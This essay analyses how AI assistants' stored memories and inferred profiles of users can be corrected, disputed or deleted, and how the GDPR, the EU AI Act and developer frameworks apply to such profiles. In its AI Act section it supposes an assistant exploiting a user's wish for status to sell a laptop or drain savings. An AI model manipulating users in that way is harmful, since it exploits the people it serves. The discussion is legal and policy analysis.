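ChatGPT's users can correct what it remembers, delete it or ask ChatGPT to stop mentioning it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. Deleting a saved entry doesn't delete the chat it came from, and the entry may remain even if the user deletes that chat. Users also can't check everything ChatGPT may draw on, because the summary they can review omits some of it. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, an OpenAI forum thread, one user complains of losing the older list of memories, which they had used to configure the assistant. This is an anecdote, but the older list did let users see and remove individual entries.

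If the user in the opening example finds the entry "disorganised" and replaces it with "well organised", the assistant then treats self-report as the truth. Deleting the entry would be less drastic, because it removes the claim without asserting the opposite.

There are good reasons to let users do either. An assistant works for its user, who has a strong claim to decide how it describes them. Many errors, such as the pasted job advertisement, are obvious only to the user. Someone may also want an entry about an illness removed for privacy, precisely because it is true.

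The objection is that the mistake may be the user's. If a disorganised user removes "disorganised" from the profile, the assistant may stop suggesting an early start on the tax return. Users also have more reason to delete unflattering entries than flattering ones, so the profile may come to resemble their self-image.

How much a user's denial should count depends on how often people deny the claim when it is true and when it is false. Suppose an assistant describes 100 users as disorganised and is right about 50 of them. Of the 50 disorganised users, 20 deny the description, as do 45 of the 50 orderly users. The assistant is right in 20 of these 65 disputes, or 31%. Deleting every disputed entry would remove 45 mistakes and 20 accurate descriptions.

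A wish for status is different, because almost everyone might deny it. In an invented example, an assistant infers that 100 users want status and is right about 50 of them. If 45 of those 50 deny it, and 48 of the other 50 do too, the assistant is right in 45 of 93 disputes, or 48%. That is barely below the 50% before anyone objected, so a denial is very weak evidence that the assistant is wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how often users are right when they dispute an assistant's inference.

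When a user disputes an inference, such as that they are disorganised, the assistant could compromise by keeping it, marked as disputed, along with the evidence. The entry might state that the user mentioned three missed deadlines between January and March and considers them exceptional. The assistant could then offer a reminder without insisting that the user is disorganised. If records or people who know the user later supported one side, the entry could change.

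Marking an inference as "disputed" instead of deleting it has drawbacks too. The profile keeps information that the user wanted removed, and a weakness that someone denies could be especially useful to a manipulator. A reader might also take "disputed" to mean that the person is in denial. If only the user relies on the profile, deleting something true mostly harms the user, so they should be free to delete it. A disputed entry makes more sense when other people, such as a tutor or a doctor, rely on the profile, because they need to know both that there is evidence and that the person disagrees.

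### Access and correction under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains much of this compromise. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which covers nearly everything an assistant stores about an account holder, including a taste in music. GPT-4o labelled only 28% of the entries in the audit as containing personal data, which suggests that it applied the label mainly to names and other identifying details.

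Inferences about a person can also count as personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam script. The court held that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person, such as an examiner's comments. A 2014 judgment had excluded the legal analysis in an immigration file, so the status of reasoning that applies rules to a person's case is still somewhat arguable. A profile entry that calls a user disorganised is much more like an examiner's comment than like that legal analysis.

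The right of access entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them, which can include more than the summary on their screen. The right to rectification lets them have inaccurate data corrected. Under the GDPR, whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. In the Nowak case, for example, the court held that a wrong exam answer is not inaccurate data, because the script correctly records what the candidate wrote. An examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they failed to record what the examiner thought. By the same reasoning, a company could argue that an entry accurately records what its model inferred, even if the model was wrong about the person.

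European data protection authorities take a broader view in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, holding that the right to rectification covers the profile as well as the data behind it. In one of their examples, a computer places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never develops the disease, since it only stated a probability. The patient may still add a supplementary statement to the record, which is close to marking the inference as disputed. A person can also require a company to restrict its use of contested data while it checks whether they are accurate.

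Under the GDPR, people can demand that a company erase their data without proving an error, for example when they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied or when the company no longer needs the data. They also have an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing. Health data have extra protection, and companies generally need explicit consent or another specific exception to use them. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, which matters for an assistant that infers depression from complaints about sleep.

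The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the rejection of a loan application. Under its preamble, companies should also use appropriate statistical procedures for profiling and minimise errors. But the law sets no minimum validity and doesn't specify whether self-report, informants or behaviour should be the criterion. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026.

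### The AI Act's bans

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies whether or not a profile is accurate. The ban, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate.

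The harm requirement excludes a lot of manipulation. An assistant that exploits a user's wish for status to sell them an expensive laptop may be manipulative in the ordinary sense, but the purchase probably doesn't count as significant harm. Draining the user's savings might. A second ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation and causes significant harm. Wanting status and lacking self-knowledge aren't among these vulnerabilities.

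*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* applies the Act's bans to general-purpose chatbots. The Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation, such as technical restrictions and user controls, before release. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are severe.

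The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition systems as those that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. An employer's assistant that detects stress in an employee's voice could therefore be illegal, but one that infers stress from the words of a typed message probably falls outside the ban. This distinction has little to do with how accurate the inferences are.

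The Act prohibits AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The false alarms in the earlier misconduct example show the danger of such predictions, though the ban would apply even to a profile that predicted well.

The Act explicitly requires accuracy only from systems it classes as high-risk, including those employers use to select job applicants. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level in the instructions. The Act doesn't specify what to check personality inferences against, so a provider could presumably report how well they agree with questionnaire answers that applicants have reason to fake.

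These high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It delayed the duties for uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The amendments kept the existing bans and added two that do not concern psychological profiles, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and one on those that produce child sexual abuse material. The whole Act will take effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

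### Manipulation in codes and company policies

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, addresses manipulation on a larger scale. Companies can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter, which is for developers of the most capable models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks to assess and reduce. This covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers, with personalised targeting mentioned as one method, so a company could follow the code and still keep a false description of an individual user.

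Developers' policies on manipulation and persuasion differ. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, saying it would handle the issue through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

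Such policies focus on how strongly a model can influence people, and the experiments on personalised persuasion suggest that this depends only slightly on personal data. A developer could therefore find that its model stays below a manipulation threshold without learning how accurate its profiles are. To check this, it would have to compare a sample of memory entries with informants' ratings and recorded behaviour, which neither the code nor these two frameworks require.
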